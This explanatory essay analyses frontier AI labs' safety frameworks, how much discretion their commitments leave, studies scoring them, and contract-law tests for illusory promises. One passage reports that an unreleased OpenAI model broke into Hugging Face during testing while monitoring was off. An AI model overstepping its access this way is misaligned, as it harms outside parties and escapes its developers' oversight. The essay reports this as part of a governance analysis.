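# How AI labs can keep discretion in their safety commitments and still be checked

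## What the labs promise and where their judgement enters

A safety framework sets out how an AI company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. The most closely watched frameworks come from the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. METR is a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Its comparison of frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve companies that have one, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, observe that lawmakers drafting new legislation increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold the companies to account.

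The labs wrote the frameworks and left many of the key decisions to their own judgement. Lawyers call that power discretion. A lab needs some of it, because nobody today can specify the right test for a model three years away. But a lab can also use its discretion to keep the words of a commitment while removing most of what they require in practice.

### The if-then form

Most frameworks are built around a promise that if a model has a certain ability (the trigger), a certain safeguard must be in place. Labs can therefore work freely on models that cannot do much harm, and outsiders know in advance which safeguard each ability should bring.

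OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the plainest example of the form. It covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI) and sets two levels in each. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model reaches the Critical level if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its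 response to Critical capabilities. The question became practical on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level.

Anthropic's early policies took the same form, defining "AI Safety Levels", each with a list of required controls. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies much less on lists. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to hold back models it could not make safe. The recommendations mostly call for "a strong argument" that a given harm will not become significantly more likely. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the risks of its models and gives its reasons for continuing.

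Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, each of which is the minimum a model must be able to do to cause a particular severe harm. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below each level, so that staff have time to prepare before a model reaches it. Once a model reaches a level at which people could misuse it, the company releases it only after an "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that body. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed several of the April 2026 changes but called the new governance section thin.

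### The parts of a commitment

In the real documents the parts of a single promise can lie far apart. OpenAI's triggers are in a table near the front, its exception for rivals comes several pages later, and an appendix spells out who has the last word. An invented commitment puts them side by side:

> If our Safety Committee reasonably concludes that a model could give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon, we will use best efforts to block that help before we release the model. We may relax this requirement if another developer has released a comparable model without such safeguards. We may revise this policy as our understanding improves. We will publish the committee's reasons, with sensitive details removed, and an outside expert will review them once a year.

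| Part | Words in the commitment | What the lab still gets to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "could give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon" | How much help is significant, and who is a novice |
| Decider | "our Safety Committee" | Who sits on it, and whether the chief executive can overrule it |
| Standard of judgement | "reasonably concludes" | How strong the evidence must be |
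| Required action | "block that help before we release the model" | What counts as blocked, and against how persistent a user |
| Effort level | "use best efforts" | How much money and delay to accept |
| Exception | "if another developer has released a comparable model without such safeguards" | Which models are comparable |
| Power to amend | "may revise this policy as our understanding improves" | When to revise, and how far |
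| Record | "publish the committee's reasons, with sensitive details removed" | Which details are sensitive |
| Reviewer | "an outside expert will review them once a year" | Who the expert is, and what the expert may see |

Each of these phrases resembles wording that careful people use when they have to make a commitment before they know the facts, and none of them is a trick.

### Why the labs want room to judge

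Tests for dangerous abilities are new, and this affects the trigger and the standard of judgement most. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was fairly exact. It called for new evaluations every three months, named placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy, and required a sixfold margin of further scaling between a tested model and the danger threshold. After a year, Anthropic (2026) recorded in the policy's version history where it had fallen short. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the placeholder tasks with others it thought better. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. The problem with the margin supports the case for discretion better than the missed deadline does, because Anthropic had promised a measurement that it turned out not to know how to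 make.

Later experience also shows that a test score alone cannot settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It redefined its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, noting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Google DeepMind also concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

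Discretion can also favour caution. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it immediately tightened its monitoring of the model. It declared the threshold met more than three weeks later. A rule triggered only by a definite test result would have allowed OpenAI to take fewer precautions in the meantime.

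The choice of who decides is partly about speed. OpenAI's leaders can act without their Safety Advisory Group, so that the group cannot "filibuster" (the framework's word), and there is a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. The drawback is that the leaders who make the final decisions are also responsible for the company's revenue and release dates.

Because threats also change, the labs avoid fixing the required action in advance. A published list of safeguards would soon be out of date, and attackers could study it. Anthropic now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and says it cannot offer guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. Google DeepMind may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level. This uncertainty also leads to softer commitments, since a lab that cannot guarantee a result can at most promise to try to achieve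 it.

Most exceptions to the labs' commitments concern competition. Anthropic argues that if one lab stops to build safeguards while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful lab will lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious, though Anthropic itself says the situation has not yet arisen. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, stays more protective than the rival and meets other conditions. But every frontier lab is a rival to the others, so each can use another's conduct as an excuse to use these exceptions.

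A full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one, and it may also contain trade secrets. Anthropic therefore reserves the right to redact its Risk Reports for public safety, intellectual property, privacy and legal reasons, but it discloses that each redaction exists. It also calls outside review an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. As a result, outsiders often see a conclusion without the evidence behind it. The conclusion may be known inside the lab without being verifiable in the legal sense, which means provable to a court, regulator or auditor.

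All of these are also reasons for labs to keep the power to amend their frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents, and Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting a text that dates mostly from 2023, now that its models are reaching the thresholds in it. The timing is awkward and probably unavoidable, because a lab learns most about whether a threshold makes sense when a model gets close to it, which is also when the threshold starts to cost money.

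### Four ways of hollowing out a promise

Suppose the lab that made the invented commitment has a new model, a launch date and a worrying test result. It has at least four ways to launch on time without openly breaking that commitment.

The committee can read the trigger narrowly. It can accept that the model helps novices plan the work and fix their mistakes, but decide that the help is not "significant" because a novice would still need a laboratory.

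Alternatively, the committee can accept that the trigger has been met, but the lab can then make only a weak effort to respond. For example, it might give two engineers a month to build a filter that stops the most obvious requests, and record this as its best efforts.

A lab can invoke the exception to relax the requirement. For example, if another developer's model has weaker safeguards and a similar score on one biology test, the lab can call the two models comparable.

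The lab can also amend the text before the committee meets, for example by changing "a novice" to "a person with no scientific training". The promise to block dangerous help would stay on the website but would no longer cover the new model.

An honest lab might do any of these things, because some help really is insignificant and some definitions are wrong. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, depends partly on a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress. In its July 2026 revision, Anthropic had to settle what happens if AI tools speed up research a great deal while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating. The argument is reasonable, but it also means the threshold is met less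 often. The same doubt applies to the evaluation deadline that Anthropic missed by three days in 2024. Anthropic then extended it from three months to six, saying that it wanted to avoid rushed and poorer tests. An outsider needs to know what the lab believed at the time, and what evidence it had, to tell a correction from an evasion.

### What contract law has to offer

Courts have long dealt with that difficulty, mostly in contract disputes. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, usually because each side gave or promised something in return for the other's promise. A party that breaks its promise without a legal excuse commits a breach, and the court will normally order it to pay for the loss.

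Suppose a large drug company buys a small one and promises the sellers a further $50 million if, in the buyer's judgement, the small firm's drug is ready for human trials. The buyer makes the decision, holds the test results and saves $50 million by saying no. If it refuses, the wording of the contract is not enough to establish whether it broke its promise, because the contract leaves the decision to its judgement. Courts often then turn to good faith, the duty to use a contractual power honestly and consistently with the bargain. The buyer can probably keep its money if it truly thought the drug unready, but it is probably in breach if its internal emails show that it thought the drug ready and simply preferred not to pay.

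Judges give reasons for such rulings, and courts generally follow what higher courts in the same legal system have decided in similar cases. These earlier decisions are called precedents. Many deal with phrases close to those in the labs' documents, such as "in its sole judgement", "reasonable efforts" and "may amend these terms at any time".

Most safety frameworks are not contracts with the public, so a citizen who believes a lab has broken its framework will usually have no claim for breach of contract. Members of the public give the lab nothing in exchange for its commitments, and the labs present the documents as their own policies. Anthropic calls its policy "voluntary" and describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". The labs also tend to cover their legal duties in separate documents. OpenAI (2026), for instance, published a Frontier Governance Framework in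 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the European Union's code of practice and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

The cases are useful mainly because they show how discretion has been judged in practice. Like the frontier lab, the drug company decides a question in which it has a stake, using evidence it controls. In the contract cases, somebody challenged the decision, both sides produced evidence, and a judge had to say whether the company had acted honestly. These cases show which wordings gave the judge something to check.

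The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that make a lab's commitments harder to check. Two companies can negotiate their wording, and a court may hold either one to a loose clause it chose to sign. The public never had that choice, so a clause that is tolerable between businesses may be too loose for a promise about catastrophic risk. A court can also order a company to hand over its emails, which a reader of a redacted Risk Report cannot do. If judges struggled to apply a phrase even with those emails, outsiders are unlikely to apply it well with less evidence.

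The relevant cases come from US states, chiefly Delaware and California, and from England and Canada. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts often hear disputes over company sales much like the invented one, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California. All these legal systems grew out of English common law, but they differ on good faith. American courts read a duty of good faith into every contract, though Delaware's judges are reluctant to use it where the text already covers the point. English law has no such general duty, but English courts limit how a party may use discretion that a contract gives it. Since 2014, Canada's Supreme Court has required every party to perform its contracts honestly. A ruling from one of these systems does not bind judges in the others.

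## How much judgement the frameworks keep, and what outsiders can verify

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how much the labs' documents commit them to. The most detailed attempt is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, first published in December 2025. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on every criterion and published their reasoning for all 780 scores. They then averaged the scores, weighting each criterion by its importance.

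Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding, since the older industries had decades of accidents to learn from. But a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more than they do without inventing anything. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading labs, and a company with less capable models can make bold promises without giving up much.

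### Where the texts stay vague

The room for improvement varies by subject. The median score for governance (who decides and who checks) was 20%, and the best combined score was 75%. For risk analysis, which includes how much risk a company will accept and how it would measure that risk, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the companies have failed to adopt governance practices that banks and airlines already use, whereas good practice in risk analysis may not exist yet. For example, a lab without a risk committee has chosen not to have one, but it may not state what chance of catastrophe it would accept because it doesn't know how to estimate that chance.

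There is a similar contrast between safeguards for security and safeguards against misuse. Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models, and it scored 74% for its security measures. No company scored above 40% for its measures against misuse, and none set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Labs have no established standards to cite for preventing AI misuse, as they do for computer security.

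The companies also lost marks for loose wording, because the researchers scored "we may consider" below "we will". Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for the largest decisions, including whether to pause development. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than half marks for its commitment to stop when its safeguards fall short. OpenAI got half marks for a fairly firm promise to halt development at its Critical level, but the promise did not cover withdrawing a model already in use. xAI also got half marks, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under that wording, xAI decides both whether a risk is unjustifiable and whether to shut the system down.

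Some companies openly defend this flexibility. Microsoft lists being "flexible and durable" among the strengths of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and tells readers to expect significant revisions. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a document that helps a company learn how to manage new risks. But they object that it limits outside checks, because an outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

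*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines who inside the company is free to do what under that framework, which a low average does not show. It uses a method from the study of design, where an "affordance" is roughly what an object lets a particular person do with it. The paper classifies each clause by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action by the chief executive, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. Only clauses that demand or refuse an action leave that person or group no choice.

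Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's framework. In their reading, it requests tests for a small minority of AI risks, touching three of the 24 categories in a catalogue kept at MIT, and allows the chief executive to overrule or bypass the advisory group. The board can reverse a decision, but they graded its oversight as a request too. The grade "refuse" appears only once in their clause-by-clause tables, for the "filibuster" sentence, so the only thing the framework firmly rules out is the safety group blocking the leadership.

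Some of these grades are too harsh. Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities, because it dropped the label "medium" from the framework. OpenAI said the label had played no part in its decisions, so "allows" would be fairer. Coggins and colleagues also argue that the framework cannot require anything because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but a contract or a statute is also just a document until somebody can enforce it. SB 53 now requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, although OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The analysis holds up best in its account of who can overrule whom, which anyone can check against the text.

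### From documents to conduct

Scores for these documents go out of date quickly, and four of the five leading labs have already replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues scored. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Google DeepMind moved from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, adding "tracked capability levels" to catch less extreme risks. Meta renamed its framework the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, and it now covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta had tested its Muse Spark model under the updated framework. xAI has published two newer texts, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53, and a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) dated June. Microsoft, outside the leading five, revised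 its framework in February. OpenAI had not finished its rewrite when it assessed Astra, so it applied the old text.

Newer versions of the frameworks would not necessarily score better. Anthropic rewrote its framework in more open wording, and xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened some commitments while the study was in progress.

The larger limit is that the researchers scored what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company's score is too low if it does more than it promises and too high if it does less. They also gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it too high to catch anything. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Rankings that use wider evidence differ. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks,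 gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, half a year after publishing a new framework.

Stelling and colleagues mention one clear case in which a lab's conduct didn't match its commitments. xAI had committed to sharing its test results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a lab normally reports them. Outsiders could catch this because anyone can see whether a model card exists.

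Most promises are harder to check, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary pledges from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers broke the pledges down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits which staff can access its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it). They scored all sixteen companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the pledges.

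The average company scored 53%. OpenAI led with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The type of pledge mattered as much as the company:

- Marking AI-generated sound and images scored 92%. Half the companies had no audio or visual models, so many of them passed by default, but the eight that did have such models still averaged 84%.
- Rewarding outsiders who report flaws scored 34%, and half the companies scored nothing. This is odd, because a reward scheme only works if people know about it.
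- Protecting model weights scored 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored nothing.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its pledge. The company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight pledges was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it guards its models. The 17% therefore mainly shows that the public cannot tell whether most companies kept that pledge. By contrast, every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them.

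Vague pledges, by contrast, were too easy to satisfy. Companies had promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta got the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the pledge offered no basis for weighing the partnerships against the encryption. They recommend that future pledges specify the goal and what evidence would show that it has been met.

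### Deciding now or deciding later

Labs could write more precise promises, but precision has drawbacks too. Legal theorists have long studied this trade-off.

The usual account of how rules differ from standards is *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes them by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers writing the rule study roads and accidents beforehand and settle on 55, while lawmakers writing the standard leave a judge to decide later, in court, whether driving at 70 on a wet night was excessive.

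Rules take more work to write, and standards take more work to use, because drivers have to guess what a judge would think and judges have to work out what the standard requires in each case. If the same situation arises millions of times, it makes sense to do that work once, in advance. Waiting takes less work when situations are rare and differ a lot, because much of the advance work would go into cases that never happen.

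On this account, a frontier lab has a good argument for standards, because it releases a few major models a year, each one differs from the last, and nobody knows much about the next one. Real clauses often mix rules and standards. For example, OpenAI's High level for biological weapons, which METR quotes, uses a standard when it covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and a rule when it fixes the baseline for comparison as the tools available in 2021.

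However, under Kaplow's standard, a judge, not the driver, decides whether the speed was excessive. Under most safety frameworks, the lab both writes the standard and decides how it applies to its own model.

Robert Scott and George Triantis applied a similar analysis to contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Companies pay for a contract at the front end, when they negotiate and draft it, and may pay again at the back end, when they have to prove something in court. Vague terms such as "best efforts" shift more of the cost to the back end than precise terms do. Sophisticated companies with expensive lawyers still choose vague terms, and Scott and Triantis argue that this is often sensible, because a court knows what happened and can pick out the evidence that matters, which the drafters could only have guessed at.

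The drug company from the previous section owes the sellers $50 million if their drug is ready for human trials. Suppose, with invented figures, that negotiating a full technical definition of "ready" would cost $400,000, and that a lawsuit over an undefined "ready" would cost $3 million. If the chance of a lawsuit is 10%, leaving the word vague costs $300,000 on average, which is less than the definition would cost. If the chance is 20%, vagueness costs $600,000 on average, and the companies should pay for the definition.

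A lab that writes "significant help" in its framework also avoids the work of drafting a more precise rule. But usually nobody can take the lab to court over the phrase, so the lab may never have to settle what it means. Vague wording therefore saves a lab more work than it saves the drug company, and labs will probably use more of it than is good for the public, even if every lab is honest.

### Known inside the lab, unproven outside

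A court can enforce a contract only if somebody can prove what happened. Economists who study contracts therefore distinguish facts that the parties can observe from facts that are also verifiable, meaning that they can be proved to an outsider such as a court. For example, two business partners may both know that one of them has stopped trying, but neither may be able to prove it to a judge.

People inside a lab often know things that outsiders cannot verify. A safety team may know that it rushed a filter to meet a launch date, even if nobody wrote that down. A low score on a weapons test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard to bring it out, and outsiders cannot tell which from the score alone. Sometimes the evidence exists in emails or test logs but never leaves the lab.

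In the summer of 2026, for example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The explanation is plausible, but a low estimate also let OpenAI use less computing. The monitoring it has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. The mistake was honest only if the staff believed the estimate at the time.

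Whether such a fact can be verified depends partly on what the lab does beforehand. If the staff had written down their estimate, with the date and their evidence, a reviewer could now compare it with the test logs. Some outsiders can also verify facts that the public can't, as with the assessors who, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, began working inside the company in 2026. A lab could show an auditor how it protects its model weights without revealing those protections to people who might try to steal them.

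### A hundred launches

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the reviewer. Suppose labs launch 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

Under a fixed rule, a lab must add the safeguards if a model scores above a certain mark on a test chosen some years earlier. The test is out of date, so it misses 6 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flags 14 of the 80 harmless ones.

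Under an open standard, a committee at the lab looks at all the evidence and decides whether the model is dangerous. It has more information than the old test used, and if it judged honestly, it would miss only 2 dangerous models and raise 4 false alarms. But safeguards cost money and take time, so the committee clears 10 of the 18 models it recognises as dangerous. A reviewer catches some share of those 10 decisions and makes the lab add the safeguards before launch.

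To compare the two, count each false alarm as a cost of 1 and each missed danger as a cost of 10.

| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 6 | 14 | 74 |
| Open standard, reviewer catches none of the self-serving calls | 12 | 4 | 124 |
| Open standard, reviewer catches 20% | 10 | 4 | 104 |
| Open standard, reviewer catches 50% | 7 | 4 | 74 |
| Open standard, reviewer catches 80% | 4 | 4 | 44 |
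| Open standard, reviewer catches all | 2 | 4 | 24 |

Without a reviewer, the better-informed committee applying an open standard does much worse than the outdated test. The two do equally well when a reviewer catches half of the committee's self-serving decisions, and the committee does better when the reviewer catches more than half.

The break-even point depends on how bad a missed danger is. If a missed danger is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the rule's errors total 6*w* + 14, measured in false alarms. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the self-serving calls, the standard's errors total (12 − 10*c*)*w* + 4. The two are equal when *c* = 0.6 − 1/*w*, which gives the 50% in the table when *w* is 10 and 59% when *w* is 100. The reviewer has to catch a larger share when the danger is more catastrophic, because the standard's advantage in false alarms counts for less. On these numbers,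 the required share stays below 60%.

The example favors the fixed rule in one respect, because it assumes that nobody games the test. A lab could test a model half-heartedly, or train it in a way that lowers its score without making it safer. If labs got 3 additional dangerous models below the threshold this way without being noticed, the rule would miss 9 dangerous models and cost 104. The open standard would then be better if the reviewer caught more than 20% of the self-serving calls. Precise wording reduces the need for a reviewer, but somebody still has to check how the lab ran the test.

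The example also assumes that the lab makes 10 self-serving calls however good the reviewer is. A lab that expects to be caught should make fewer, depending on how much it would lose. Suppose a self-serving call saves a lab $100 million by avoiding a delay, and a lab that is caught loses the saving and pays a penalty as well. If the penalty is also $100 million, the call isn't worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 50%. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. If that were the only penalty and the lab cared only about money, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 99% to deter the call.

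## Promises that leave the company free to do nothing

A reviewer can catch a lab breaking a commitment only if the lab could do something that would break it. Some sentences in safety frameworks sound like commitments but are consistent with anything the lab might do. Contract lawyers call this an illusory promise.

### Words that leave everything optional

American judges often take their definitions from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, although it isn't a statute. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 1981 as a summary of the case law. Section 2, reprinted in Davis (2017), *Contracts in United States Common Law*, defines a promise as showing an intention "to act or refrain from acting in a specified way", so that the other person can fairly understand "that a commitment has been made". Someone can therefore make a promise without ever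 meaning to keep it. Saying "I'll help if I feel like it" isn't a promise, even if the speaker fully intends to help.

Under a comment in the Restatement on cases like the half-hearted helper, words that make performance "entirely optional" for the speaker "do not constitute a promise". Judge Battaglia quoted the comment in *Cheek v. United Healthcare of the Mid-Atlantic, Inc* (2003), a decision of Maryland's highest court.

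Under section 77, a promise that lets the speaker choose which of several things to do counts as consideration if each of those things would have been worth bargaining for on its own. Consideration is what each side gives or promises in return. LSD.law's dictionary entry *alternative promise* gives the example of someone who promises either to paint a house or to mow the lawn. The owner doesn't know which of the two she will get, but she will get one. If the painter could choose to do nothing instead, the painter would have promised her nothing.

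If a painter who promised to either paint or mow does neither, a court would base the owner's damages on whichever job was worth less, according to an older treatise (*Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*). In practice, this makes a promise with a choice in it worth only as much as its least valuable option.

### A patient creditor and an idle agent

In an 1895 New York case, a man who owed an overdue debt gave his creditor a note, a written promise to pay on demand. His wife endorsed it, which made her liable as well. The creditor testified that, in return for her signature, he told them, "I will hold it until such time as I want my money." He waited about two years, then sued the wife for payment.

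The wife won in *Strong v. Sheffield*. Chief Judge Andrews accepted that an agreement to wait is normally good consideration. If the creditor had agreed to wait six months, or simply for a reasonable time, she would have received something for her signature. But he had agreed to wait only until he wanted his money, so he could have sued as soon as he had the note without breaking his word. Although he waited two years, the court judged the exchange "by the agreement, and not by what was done under it".

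Andrews also explained that if the couple had asked for time and the creditor had given it without promising anything, his waiting could have been enough to make the agreement binding. The creditor lost because the two sides had exchanged promises, and his committed him to nothing.

The same court was more generous in 1917. Lady Duff-Gordon was a fashion designer whose name helped sell dresses, hats and fabrics. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right, for at least a year, to place her endorsement on other people's designs and to sell or license her own, in return for half the profits. Wood complained that she then endorsed goods without telling him and kept the money. She replied that there was no contract to break, since he had never promised to do any work.

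Cardozo (1917), in *Wood v. Duff-Gordon*, agreed that Wood had not expressly promised to make any effort, but held that the contract implied a promise to make reasonable efforts to earn profits from Lady Duff-Gordon's name. She had given Wood exclusive rights for a year in return for only half the profits, so if he did nothing, she would earn nothing. The contract also described Wood's business organisation as suited to this work, which suggested that he would use it. Wood had promised to send monthly accounts and to take out whatever patents and copyrights he judged necessary. Cardozo took these duties as further evidence, because they would have been worthless if Wood never had to look for business. Later courts have cited the case hundreds of times, though the vote was only four to three.

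Wood and Lady Duff-Gordon both wanted to make money from her name, and their arrangement made sense only if he tried. The creditor wanted his money while the wife wanted more time, and her signature was useful to him even if he never waited a day. Wood's contract also didn't mention his efforts, so Cardozo could add a duty to make them. The creditor had explicitly kept the freedom to collect whenever he liked, so a court that added a waiting period would have been contradicting him.

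### What would break this sentence?

Under section 33 of the Restatement, which Davis also reprints, the terms of a contract must provide a basis "for determining the existence of a breach". Together with the two cases, this suggests a short test for any commitment:

1. Read the sentence in the way that suits the company best, and name something the company could do that would break it.
2. If nothing would, check whether the company was silent about its duty or expressly kept its freedom. A reader can fill a silence as Cardozo did, if the arrangement would be pointless unless the company tried.
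3. If the company can choose between several things, find the least demanding one. The company has promised that much and no more.

A sentence in a safety framework can pass this test and still be unenforceable, because most frameworks aren't contracts with the public. Under section 21 of the Restatement, a speaker who makes clear that a promise has no legal effect may prevent a contract from forming, but he has still made a promise. Anthropic's policy can therefore contain promises even though the company describes it as "voluntary", and whether it does depends on the individual sentences.

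Version 3.4 of the policy includes a roadmap of goals for improving security, safeguards and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", so missing one breaks no promise. There is a case that Anthropic has an implied duty to try, because it promises to report on whether it has met its goals. Those reports would be pointless if it didn't have to attempt the goals, just as Wood's monthly accounts would have been if he had no duty to try. But Anthropic expressly kept its freedom, as the creditor did, and its customers pay it whether or not it meets the roadmap. The promise to report is firmer, and Anthropic would break it by leaving a missed goal out of its next Risk Report.

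Anthropic also writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or release to make its models safer, even where none of its specific commitments about competitors applies. Its leaders would break this promise only if they didn't seriously consider a pause. An afternoon's discussion that ended in a decision to carry on would comply, and outsiders couldn't tell if the discussion had lasted only five minutes. When Anthropic added this idea in April 2026, it used even weaker wording in its version history, writing that it "may consider pausing". It described that month's revisions as mostly clarifications.

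By contrast, when a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with the description or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose a report states that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights, and a month later Anthropic decides that one is enough. The change would break the promise only if Anthropic failed to report it.

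Anthropic can meet this commitment either by keeping a safeguard or by disclosing that it has gone. Both are worth something to the public, so the promise is real, but it guarantees only the less valuable option, disclosure. Anthropic also says that it "should make a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk, which is a promise to try. The disclosure duty has gaps too. Anthropic decides which changes are noteworthy, and it will generally report them in the next Risk Report, which may be six months away. It can also avoid the duty by describing fewer safeguards in the first place. Even so, having to announce a weaker safeguard gives a lab a reason to hesitate before weakening it.

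The same test sorts other sentences in the policy:

| Anthropic's commitment | What would break it |
|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Seven months without a report |
| To share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees | Sharing one with 150 |
| To "maintain or improve on" its current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Replacing the filters that block dangerous requests with weaker ones |
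| To "aim to minimize redactions" | Very little, short of an admission that nobody tried |
| "We broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk, once AI can automate AI research | Nothing, since a sincere expectation can turn out wrong |

Most of the commitments that Anthropic could clearly break concern reports and procedures. An important exception is its promise to maintain existing protections, which covers the safeguards themselves, although Anthropic says the specifics may change. For future, more dangerous models, Anthropic mainly promises to explain its decisions. It could keep all of those promises while the risk from its models grew, as long as it published its reasons.

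### Pausing without having promised to

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic actually paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

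Anthropic supported the delay by reassigning staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

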